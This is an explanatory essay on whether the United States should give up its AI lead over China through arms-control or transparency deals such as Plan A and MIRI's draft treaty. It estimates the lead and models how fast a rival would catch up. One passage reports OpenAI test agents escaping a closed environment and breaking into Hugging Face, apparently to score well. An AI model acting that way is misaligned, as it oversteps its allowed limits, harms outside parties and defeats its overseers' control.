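# Giving up a national lead in AI for transparency and arms control with a rival

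## The choice facing the country that leads

The United States has the most capable AI systems, and China is its closest rival. Several groups of researchers want the two countries to end their contest through arms control, meaning agreed limits between potential enemies on what they build, hold or use. Each would slow its development of the most powerful AI and let the other check its compliance, and in some versions both would publish their research. The United States would give up more than China because it has a lead to lose. That lead is the advantage of its best AI systems over China's, usually given in months.

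In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed a deal with China called Plan A, under which the whole world could see nearly everything that AI researchers can see about how the best systems work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI systems, would like to see this happen and thinks it would make AI far easier to govern. She wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that month that it would require the United States to "willingly give up a huge chunk of its geopolitical lead against China". She added in a footnote that the American advantage in chips and data centres, another large part of the lead, would probably shrink under the plan, which would regulate those too.

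In return, the leader would get time to work out how to build very powerful AI safely, without fearing that China would use the delay to overtake it. It could also see what Chinese laboratories were doing. Supporters say the agreement would also reduce the risk of war with a rival that fears being left helpless, and leave less power in the hands of a few AI companies.

These things are hard to weigh against each other. The leader gives up something it already holds, early on. In return, over a decade or more, it gets a lower chance of disasters that might never have happened, and it shares that benefit with everyone else, including China. One half of the trade is also easier to undo than the other, because a government can withdraw a promise to slow down overnight, but nobody can withdraw a published training method.

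### Frontier models, compute and loss of control

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest systems behind ChatGPT or Claude. Developers train such a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. An automatic process works through enormous amounts of data and adjusts the model's weights until the model performs well. The weights are hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, and anyone who has them can run the model.

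Training an AI model takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need around a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, they would need about two years to perform 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took three times as many operations. To train such models faster, developers run thousands of chips at once in very large buildings.

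Compute is part of the American lead, since more of it produces better models, and it is the part of AI that an inspector can most easily count. Progress also comes from better algorithms, which are much harder to count. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year.

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims nobody intended and people can no longer correct the systems or switch them off. A mild case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents on a hard hacking task in a closed environment. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the software around them, got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a separate company, apparently to do well on the test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote Plan A with five others, discussed the case in 80,000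 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded that month. He said that every element of the incident had been seen before and that the agents' aim was short-term, but he worries about the same behaviour in systems that run companies or wars. The incident is good evidence that developers cannot reliably keep their agents within set limits, but much weaker evidence about what more capable systems would aim for.

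The proposals in this field respond to fears of a far larger failure, in which superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) permanently disempowers humanity. Another fear is that superintelligence could arrive through an intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that would follow if AI systems did the research that improves AI. Opinions on the danger differ enormously. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Kokotajlo thinks that loss of control is more likely than not if the current race continues.

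### Why two worried countries might race anyway

Two old ideas from the study of conflict explain why the two governments might not slow down, even if both took such risks seriously.

A security dilemma arises when one country's efforts to protect itself make another less safe, so that the second country arms too and both end up worse off. AI is a difficult case because a model that finds weaknesses in a country's own computer networks will also find them in other countries' networks. An American official may see the lead as protection, but Kokotajlo asks how it would look to a Russian president who has a large nuclear arsenal and suspects that American AI might invent a counter to it any month now.

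The prisoner's dilemma models a similar problem with numbers. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to restrain their AI development or to race. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the value of the outcome to the United States and the second is its value to China.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

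The United States scores higher by racing, whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if China races. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. An agreement that each side can check can let both hold back, because it removes the chance to race while the other does not.

The table fits the AI case imperfectly because it treats the two countries as equals, when one is ahead. A leader that expects to win may value an open race at more than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint. The exchange can appeal only to a leader that prefers a shared slowdown to a race it is currently winning.

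The table also leaves out loss of control. Suppose that racing, by one country or both, carries a probability *q* of a catastrophe that leaves each side with a payoff of −*L*. If China shows restraint, racing is now worth 4(1 − *q*) − *qL* to the United States, against 3 for restraint. Racing is the better choice only while *q* is below 1/(4 + *L*). With *L* at zero, a catastrophe is only a little worse than being left behind, and the threshold is 25%. With *L* at 6 it is 10%, and with *L* at 20 about 4%. Two officials who agree on the probability of a catastrophe can therefore still disagree about the deal if they differ on how bad the catastrophe would be.

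If China races anyway, the United States faces the same risk of catastrophe whether or not it joins in, and it still does better by racing, since 2(1 − *q*) exceeds 1(1 − *q*). On these assumptions, fear of AI makes each side willing to stop only if it is sure that the other has stopped. Almost every proposal therefore relies heavily on verification, the means by which each side checks that the other is keeping an agreement. The payoffs are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If it adds a good deal, a leading country that fears AI may do better to hold back even if its rival races.

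### Four courses

A leading country can do roughly four things, and they have different effects on its lead.

1. It can race on. The lead then lasts for as long as American developers outpace Chinese ones, and it may grow.
2. It can slow down alone. The lead then shrinks as China keeps moving, and if the United States stopped completely it might vanish in about six months, by the estimate of Scher and colleagues.
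3. It can agree a mutual freeze. The capability gap, the distance between the two countries' best systems on a common scale of ability, then stays roughly as it is, but the leader can no longer widen it.
4. It can agree a regime that lets the rival catch up. The lead then falls towards zero while both countries keep advancing.

A leading country can keep racing and still be willing to bargain. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead, partly to gain time to manage risks and partly to gain leverage. It also recommends faster work on the verification technology that distrustful countries would need for an agreement. IFP, a think tank, similarly wants a consortium of government and industry to build and deploy such tools. On this view, a longer lead is something to bargain with later. But a country whose position keeps improving may never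 decide it is time to bargain.

People disagree about how much the leading country would lose by slowing down alone. Kokotajlo expects China to gain only a little, because so much of its progress comes from American ideas, products and leaks. He suggests requiring AI companies to devote 80% of their compute to customers and 20% to research and training, which may now take about half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. His view that China would gain little is consistent with the six-month figure, which is for a full stop. If the leader stops, a follower can catch up by copying its existing work, but a leader that only slows down keeps producing new work to copy. Kokotajlo called these thoughts tentative, and he assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated American AI companies.

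### A mutual freeze: the MIRI draft treaty

A November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the most detailed proposal for a freeze. It would bar every country from training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could use more than 10²³ operations to train them further.

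To make those limits checkable, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s into declared, monitored facilities. A council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the arrangement by consensus.

The treaty would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues dislike this ban but think it is unavoidable. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and would then fall below the monitoring threshold. The freeze might last for decades, until researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend.

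Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of their proposed agreement. They write that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", that verification risks leaking sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. The draft's terms suggest what they mean by ceding the lead. The United States would keep its better models but lose the right to build on them. Its chips, a large part of its advantage, would be subject to joint inspection, and China would have an equal veto over when development resumed. A lead is valuable largely because of the further progress it allows, which the treaty would stop. They accept this because they think that even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable. They also concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

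### Letting the rival catch up: Plan A

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. It is a story in which the American government makes good choices and everyone else acts in their own interest. According to the passages quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States still has a significant lead over China in 2029, and its advantage in compute would widen that lead. Without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, but the two countries agree to declare their compute, pause all new training, and negotiate the terms for resuming it.

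Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours the plan's four principles, roughly in order of importance. The first is to gain time by forbidding an intelligence explosion and letting AI improve at about the same pace as in the past. The second is total research transparency, which opens frontier research to everyone but keeps model weights and customer data protected. The third is to spread AI widely, so that companies in many countries reach the frontier. The fourth is to make progress reversible, so that if the deal collapses, the rivals can destroy the data centres each has built since the deal began.

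Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes the later stages in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). From the early 2030s, both countries raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s, they pause at systems about as able as the best human experts and set very large numbers of them to work on alignment. Superintelligence comes in 2040, though Alexander says this date serves the story and waiting longer would be fine if safety required it.

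The principle of spreading AI widely is the hardest for the leading country to accept. Kokotajlo says Plan A should let other companies and countries catch up, and that this happens almost automatically once fast progress stops and research is open. Plan A gives up the lead on purpose because it regards a monopoly on powerful AI as dangerous in itself, whoever holds it. Alexander calls the result an "enforced tie", which suits China because it is currently losing.

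Making the deal reversible would protect the leader only in part. Kokotajlo wants a failed deal to return the world roughly to where it stood before. Destroying new data centres would do that for compute, but China would still have the ideas it had studied for years. If the deal collapsed in 2035, the United States would not regain its old lead in know-how, even if it regained its lead in chips.

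A freeze would preserve the leading country's advantage, but the AI Futures Project expects that even a well-run freeze could collapse within a decade or so into another dangerous race. It wants to use the time before then to make AI safe. Alexander adds that a small stock of hidden chips becomes more dangerous the longer everyone else pauses development. The project's disagreement with MIRI is narrower than it looks, because it depends mostly on how long a treaty would last and whether more capable AI would help with alignment. In the discussion under its announcement, the project conceded that a full stop "might even be better than Plan A".

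The two groups differ more sharply on how much risk they would accept. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world adopts Plan A, which is above the level that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable, but he regards every alternative as worse. Kokotajlo's group gives the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. In an interview for Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo said it was still good to recommend what would actually be good, even if the audience would probably not listen.

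### Three costs that are easy to confuse

The complaint that a deal would "hand AI to China" can refer to three separate losses.

Lost advantage means that the lead shrinks or that the leader can do less with it. This would happen even if China kept every promise and inspectors learned nothing useful. Slowing down alone is the clearest example, because the United States would lose ground without revealing anything. Cotra's remark is about this loss, in which she includes compute as well as ideas.

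The leading country would expose secrets to its rival through inspection or publication. Some bear directly on the lead, such as a better way of training models. Others, such as personal records in the training data, classified material and trade secrets, would do harm even if the rival never caught up. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could read code and data at the facility but could not take any away, which limits the exposure but does not eliminate it. Plan A would expose much more. Cotra notes that it would essentially wipe out the intellectual property of some of the world's most powerful companies, so shareholders, rather than the state, would bear much of the loss.

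Exposure to cheating is the danger that the leader holds back while the rival secretly does not. It does no harm if the rival is honest, but it could do more harm than the other two combined if the rival reaches superintelligence first. Closer inspection reduces this danger but usually exposes more secrets. Better tools could ease this tradeoff. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that near-term research could make verification less expensive and reduce the security concerns it raises, though he expects severe political obstacles to detailed checks on AI inside weapons.

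Openness can also help a country that cheats. One reader of Plan A proposed a closed version, in which Chinese officials and researchers would work permanently inside American laboratories, and Americans inside Chinese ones, with nothing published. Another pointed out that if someone then found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know about it and either could use it in secret. Full publication would give them the same knowledge. This is one reason Plan A keeps model weights closed, because a covert project that had them could attempt an intelligence explosion without first training a capable model.

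## How large the American lead is and how long it would last

In late 2026, the best Chinese AI models are about as capable as the best American models were six to eight months earlier. If the United States stopped now, China's progress would slow, because much of it comes from American work. The time China would then need to reach the present American level, called the catch-up time, may be about twice the lead.

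### The lead in months

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmark tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, scored 145. OpenAI's o3, released that April, scored 147, so Kimi was about seven months behind. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, also released that November, scored 154, about nine points above Kimi. The scores for Kimi and o3 could each be off by about two points in either direction, which is enough to change the estimated lag by a month or more. Gemini's score could be about five points too low.

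The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, reached a similar figure by another method. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark task's difficulty from which models solve which tasks. In April, CAISI (2026) used this method on DeepSeek V4 Pro, with tasks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

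DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI is part of the US government, so it is not a neutral party, but its estimate is still more credible because it chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included two that were not public. A developer can more easily tune a model for tests it can see.

By the summer of 2026, the lag looked a little shorter. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, from June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

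Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, came out in July. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested only its hacking ability, and they call the results preliminary. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws. These scores do not convert neatly into months, but they show a large difference in a skill that governments care about.

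The most recent estimates are close to Epoch AI's long-run average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) puts China six to seven months behind. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from the same month, puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. The lag may be growing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that it could reach nine months as export controls and measures against copying take effect.

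All these figures depend on release dates. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The ChinaTalk analysis adds about two months to the American lead for this reason, though that is a personal estimate. New models also arrive at irregular intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has an exact American equivalent. Matching it to the next better or next worse American model makes the lag too short or too long, respectively. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to compare smooth lines fitted to both countries' results.

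Epoch AI also compares open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. This gap is related to the one between the countries, and easy to mistake for it, because most leading Chinese companies publish their weights. But it counts American open models among the followers and excludes closed Chinese models from them.

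### Why other measures show almost no gap

News reports in 2026 often described the lead as nearly gone. Stanford University's annual AI Index put the performance gap at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in the middle of the year, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. When Kimi K3 came out, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

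Two models can get similar scores even if one is half a year ahead, because many benchmarks have become so easy that the best models all score near the top. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 95.5% on competition mathematics problems, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 97.7%. But on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. The average gap depends on how many tests of each kind are included. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the gap has "closed almost completely", but it warns in the same passage that AI is outpacing the tests and that their reliability is in doubt.

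The American lead may hardly matter for ordinary work. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a trial in which Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI asked seven models to build a website for a fictional coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly. The job cost $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5. The lag in months is the better guide for a government worried about automated hacking or AI that improves AI, because those concerns depend on the hardest tasks, where the gap is widest.

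### Compute and export controls

The ChinaTalk analysis cites an IFP estimate that the leading American laboratories have about sixteen times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP calculates that an advantage of this size should by itself put the United States about 13 months ahead.

Sixteen times the compute gives a lead of only 13 months because each step in capability multiplies the compute needed. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds roughly three months. An agreement that halved American compute and left China's alone would therefore shorten that lead by about three months. The United States could give up a lot of chips and still keep some of the benefit of having more, but three months is a large part of its current lead of six or seven months.

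The United States restricts sales of the most advanced chips to China. Anthropic calls these controls "incredibly successful" and says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close only through talent, loopholes and copying. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it has an interest in this account. The sixteenfold ratio fits the claim, but American companies also have far more money to spend on chips, so the ratio doesn't show how large it would be without the controls.

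China's own chips do not yet make up the shortfall. Training a large model requires moving data between thousands of chips, and slow connections leave the chips idle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Nvidia's connection technology is more than ten times faster than the standard Huawei used for its Ascend 910C chip. Huawei has since developed a better connection, but it has less than half the capacity of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Chinese hardware to keep catching up but sees major bottlenecks in domestic supply.

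Despite the controls, Chinese companies can get American chips by smuggling them, renting them in other countries, or buying those that Washington licenses for sale. Axios reports that they have obtained restricted Nvidia chips, and the ChinaTalk analysis says that Washington may soon close off renting abroad. By the same arithmetic, extra chips would shorten the American lead by about three months if they doubled China's compute and by about two weeks if they raised it by 10%, however they were obtained. Licensing sales on a large scale could therefore reduce the lead much more than small leaks would.

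China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this is less of an advantage in AI than people often claim, because industry uses almost two-thirds of the power and electricity cannot replace the advanced chips and memory that China lacks. Cheap power does help China run less efficient chips. Qian's argument is convincing for a slowdown of a year or two but weaker for an agreement that lasts ten years or more, since China might by then make enough good chips for electricity to become the limit.

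### Methods and copying

With a sixteenth of the American compute, China should be about 13 months behind. IFP thinks the actual gap is smaller mostly because of distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. This takes far fewer resources than discovering the same abilities from scratch, and IFP estimates that it shortens the gap by about six and a half months.

Distillation is one form of diffusion, in which a follower advances by using the leader's ideas, publications, products or stolen secrets. The ChinaTalk analysis calls diffusion "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. A laboratory a few months behind can adopt methods that others have already shown to work, buy specialised training data for a fraction of the original price, and may hear about new techniques from researchers or spies. The analysis concludes that China would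 be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

Subtracting six and a half months from 13, as IFP's figures suggest, gives roughly the lead that researchers observe, but this match is weaker support than it looks. IFP based its estimate for distillation on scarce evidence, including experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model, and the calculation leaves out other kinds of diffusion and any Chinese advantage in efficiency. The ChinaTalk analysis casts doubt on such an advantage, citing Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who argues that there is little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to find better algorithms faster than those with more.

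If the Anthropic accusations recounted in the ChinaTalk analysis are right, Chinese companies copy on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had drawn 16 million exchanges from its models. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these, mainly for programming by AI agents. In September, Anthropic attributed a campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. These numbers measure effort, but not how much the Chinese models improved as a result.

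American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect bulk copying. Anthropic says early evidence points to a fall of 90–99% in the data that copiers collect. OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both companies are reporting on their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. Programming skill is especially hard to protect, because a customer can see which files an AI agent edits and which tests it runs, and a copier can check the resulting code by running it. The defences may therefore do least to protect the most valuable part of the lead, since programming is the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

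Copying has limits even when nobody tries to stop it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying probably cannot make up for a tenfold difference in compute. A follower that learned a new method on the day of its release would still need about three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could simply copy what works.

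### Talent, money and deployment

America's advantage in talent depends partly on people from China. Qian cites research that found that, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. However, The Next Web, citing Stanford's index, reports that the flow of AI talent to the United States has dropped by 89%. That drop is compatible with the high retention rate because it concerns only new arrivals. Together, the findings suggest that the advantage is safe for a few years but less so over the life of a long treaty.

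The difference in money is larger. American companies received $285.9 billion in private AI investment in Stanford's latest count, against $12.4 billion for Chinese ones. These figures leave out state funding, so they probably exaggerate the difference. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Money helps mainly by buying chips and hiring researchers, so its effect is not a separate number of months to add to the others.

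The American lead is least secure in deployment, the use of AI across an economy. ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as the chatbot of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, has monthly users. But Chinese models are cheap, and companies can run them on their own machines. El Financiero reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models on local servers. The San Francisco start-up Polsia cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a MiniMax model. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem.

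China is ahead in some related fields. By Stanford's figures, it installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate and files 69.7% of the world's AI patents. These advantages don't put its models at the frontier, but a country with more robots and electricity may get more out of the same model. That would matter more if an agreement stopped models from improving.

### What an agreement would do to each part

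Research transparency and compute limits would affect different parts of the lead. The table is based on Plan A's kind of transparency, which would still protect model weights and customer data.

| Part of the lead | Effect of research transparency | Effect of a cap on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Leaves the chips where they are | Freezes the ratio if both countries stop building; shrinks it if both face the same ceiling |
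| Methods | Transfers most of this advantage to China | Slows the discovery of new methods, since experiments need compute |
| Talent | Passes on what researchers can write down; the researchers stay | Leaves the researchers in place with less to work with |
| Money | Makes exclusive methods worth less to investors | Stops money from buying larger training runs |
| Deployment | Leaves customers and their data with the companies | Depends on whether the cap covers chips that serve customers |

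How much of its lead the United States would keep under a compute cap depends on what is capped. If both countries stopped adding chips, the United States would keep its sixteenfold advantage. MIRI's draft treaty instead sets the same limit on every training run in the world. American companies could still use their extra chips to serve more customers, but not to train better models than China's. This would remove most of what compute contributes to the lead without requiring any chips to be destroyed.

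Under transparency without a compute cap, China would learn American methods but would still lack the compute to use them as fully. If IFP is right that compute alone is worth 13 months, the United States would keep a real advantage. Plan A combines transparency with a compute cap, so it would erode both large parts of the lead, methods and compute.

### How long the lead would last after a halt

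In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how quickly a follower catches up. The model divides the follower's progress into its own research and diffusion from the leader. In the simple version, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month, so it is fast when the gap is wide and slows as the gap narrows.

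If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + u), where u = δG/a.

The symbols mean the following:

- T* is the catch-up time in months.
- G is the capability gap at the moment of the halt. Gan measures it on an index that runs from 0, where AI automates the engineering of AI systems, to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field.
- a is the capability that the follower adds each month through its own research.
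- δ (delta) is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month through diffusion.
- u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

To derive the formula, let g be the gap that remains t months after the halt. The gap changes at a rate of −(a + δg), because the rival's own research and diffusion both reduce it and the leader adds nothing to it. This gives g = (G + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ. Setting g to zero and solving for t gives T*.

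Before the halt, a follower that keeps pace with the leader gains a + δG each month. The lead in months is the time it would need to cover the gap G at that speed, or G/(a + δG). Catching up takes longer than that because the follower slows down once the leader stops.

With a lead of 6 months and a u of 3.9, diffusion supplies 3.9 parts of the follower's progress for every part from its own research, or about 80% of the total. These two numbers imply a δ of about 0.133, so diffusion closes about 13% of the remaining gap each month. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4.9, about 1.59, by 0.133 gives about 12 months. The next table, calculated from Gan's formula, shows the gap over that year.

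| Months after the halt | Gap remaining | Follower's speed, compared with before the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 59% | 67% |
| 6 | 31% | 45% |
| 9 | 12% | 30% |
| 12 | 0% | 20% |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six to close the rest. By the end, it has almost nothing left to copy and progresses at a fifth of its original speed. Without diffusion, it would keep its original speed and catch up in six months. The MIRI researchers estimate that China could draw level about six months after an American halt, which therefore fits a China that depends little on American work.

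If the rate of diffusion, δ, doubled at the moment of the halt and nothing else changed, the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about 8. If δ halved, the catch-up time would rise to about 16 months. Both figures come from the simple formula. Gan's full model, in which the follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows and its models improve, gives 14.9 months for halved diffusion.

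Gan offers these numbers as an illustration, not as measurements of either country. The 6-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time come from judgements by the AI Futures Project. In Gan's full model, for both to be true, the follower must receive diffusion equal to 81% of its initial progress. Because the 81% is derived from the 12-month catch-up time, it cannot be used as evidence for it. The result is also sensitive to the assumed lead. With the same catch-up time, the simple formula gives a diffusion share of 94% for a 4-month lead and 58% for an 8-month lead.

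IFP's compute ratio allows a rough check from outside the model. Gan assumes that the speed of research grows with the square root of compute, so a country with a sixteenth of the compute would do its own research at about a quarter of the leader's speed. If that country keeps pace, diffusion must supply the other three-quarters. Starting 6 months behind, it would then take about 11 months to catch up if the leader halted. That is close to Gan's figure, but it depends on the square-root assumption. If a sixteenth of the compute allowed half the leader's speed, catching up would take only about 8 months. The claim that the United States could halt for a year without losing first place therefore depends on China's own research being slow, which outsiders cannot observe well.

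In Gan's full model, a follower that is 6 months behind but has the same research capacity as the leader catches up in 4.4 months without diffusion. An agreement that let China build up to the American level of compute would therefore cut the time available for a response, even if the capability gap stayed the same.

### Slowing down without stopping

Most proposals for the United States to act alone involve a slowdown, which Gan's model treats separately. If the leader keeps advancing at speed ν (nu), the gap g grows by ν each month and shrinks by a + δg. It settles at (ν − a)/δ, where the two balance.

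If ν is at least as large as a, this resting point is zero or higher, and the follower never overtakes the leader. If ν is smaller than a, the gap reaches zero in a finite time and the follower passes, unless the leader reaches the end of the race first. Once the two are level, the follower has nothing left to copy, so diffusion cannot carry it past the leader. From then on, the side whose own research is faster wins.

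In the 6-month example, the follower's own research runs at about a fifth of the leader's full speed. If the leader slowed to a tenth of its full speed, it would lose first place after about 16 months. At half speed, it would never lose first place, but the gap would shrink to 37% of its original size and the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about 7. At three-quarters speed, the catch-up time would settle at about 10 months. Half speed and three-quarters speed match the range of slowdown that Kokotajlo expects from his proposal to limit research to 20% of compute. On these assumptions, his proposal would keep the United States ahead, but by a noticeably smaller margin.

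Gan's full model gives the leader even more room to slow down. In that model, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's speed when both have equally capable models. Because speed grows with the square root of compute, the leader can match the follower's pace by putting about 0.86% of its compute into research, compared with the 50% it uses at full speed. If the leader cuts that share to 0.5% to give safety research more compute, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The 0.86% is the minimum for staying in first place and would leave the leader barely ahead. The estimate also depends on research capacity growing equally fast in both countries, so a Chinese breakthrough in chip production would raise the minimum.

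These results suggest that the United States can slow down by more than its lead without falling behind. In Gan's model, the leader can halt completely for up to the catch-up time, which can be twice the lead. A moderate slowdown has no such limit, provided that the leader still moves faster than the follower's own research. Qian quotes the more common view from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that do not slow down will pull ahead. The ChinaTalk analysis reaches a conclusion similar to Gan's for different reasons. It predicts that limits on American compute would erase a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it, and argues that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

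The United States could also lengthen the time a follower needs to catch up. In Gan's full model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for tighter limits on hardware, extends it from 12 months to 13.3. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter extends it to 13.5 months, and halving diffusion extends it the most, to 14.9 months. Gan does not estimate what these measures would cost or whether they are feasible, so the comparison cannot show which policy is best.

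Holding back new models is one way to reduce diffusion. The ChinaTalk analysis considers a case in which copying is worth about six months of progress to China, and American laboratories keep their models private for an extra six months. Chinese laboratories would then miss six months' worth of new models to learn from, and the real gap might stay the same or even widen. Customers would see a smaller gap because they couldn't use the best American models.

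Research transparency would speed up diffusion, and its effect would grow with time. If transparency doubled δ while the United States kept moving at full speed, the capability gap in the 6-month example would settle at half its former size, with most of the change in the first six months or so. The lead would then be 3 months and the catch-up time 6 months. If the United States published its methods first and halted later, China would need about half as long to catch up after the halt as it would if the United States halted today.

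## What a lead can be used for

How much the United States would lose by giving up six months of lead depends on how it would have used that time. It could use it to gain power over China, influence the rules and markets for AI, or take more care with its own systems. The lead could also do harm if China feared it enough to attack.

### Power over the rival

President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (reported in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). This would be true if a lead in AI could become a decisive advantage, one large enough for its holder to impose its will on rivals and keep them from recovering. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this a strategic monopoly. They think seeking one would be reckless, but they explain how it might happen. The argument that a lead could produce such a monopoly needs five premises.

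1. AI systems become able to do AI research without human help.
2. Research then speeds up greatly, and the gains do not quickly level off.
3. The leader gets there first, and the rival cannot copy its results fast enough to stay close.
4. The better AI gives the leader weapons that overcome the rival's forces, including its nuclear forces.
5. The leader keeps control of the AI, and the rival does not stop the project in time.

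The second and third premises explain why a few months might be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, running in 10,000 copies. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. A country that started six months early would make what used to be five years of progress before its rival began. If the rival then sped up by the same factor, it would still be six months behind, but the capability gap would be about ten times as wide as before.

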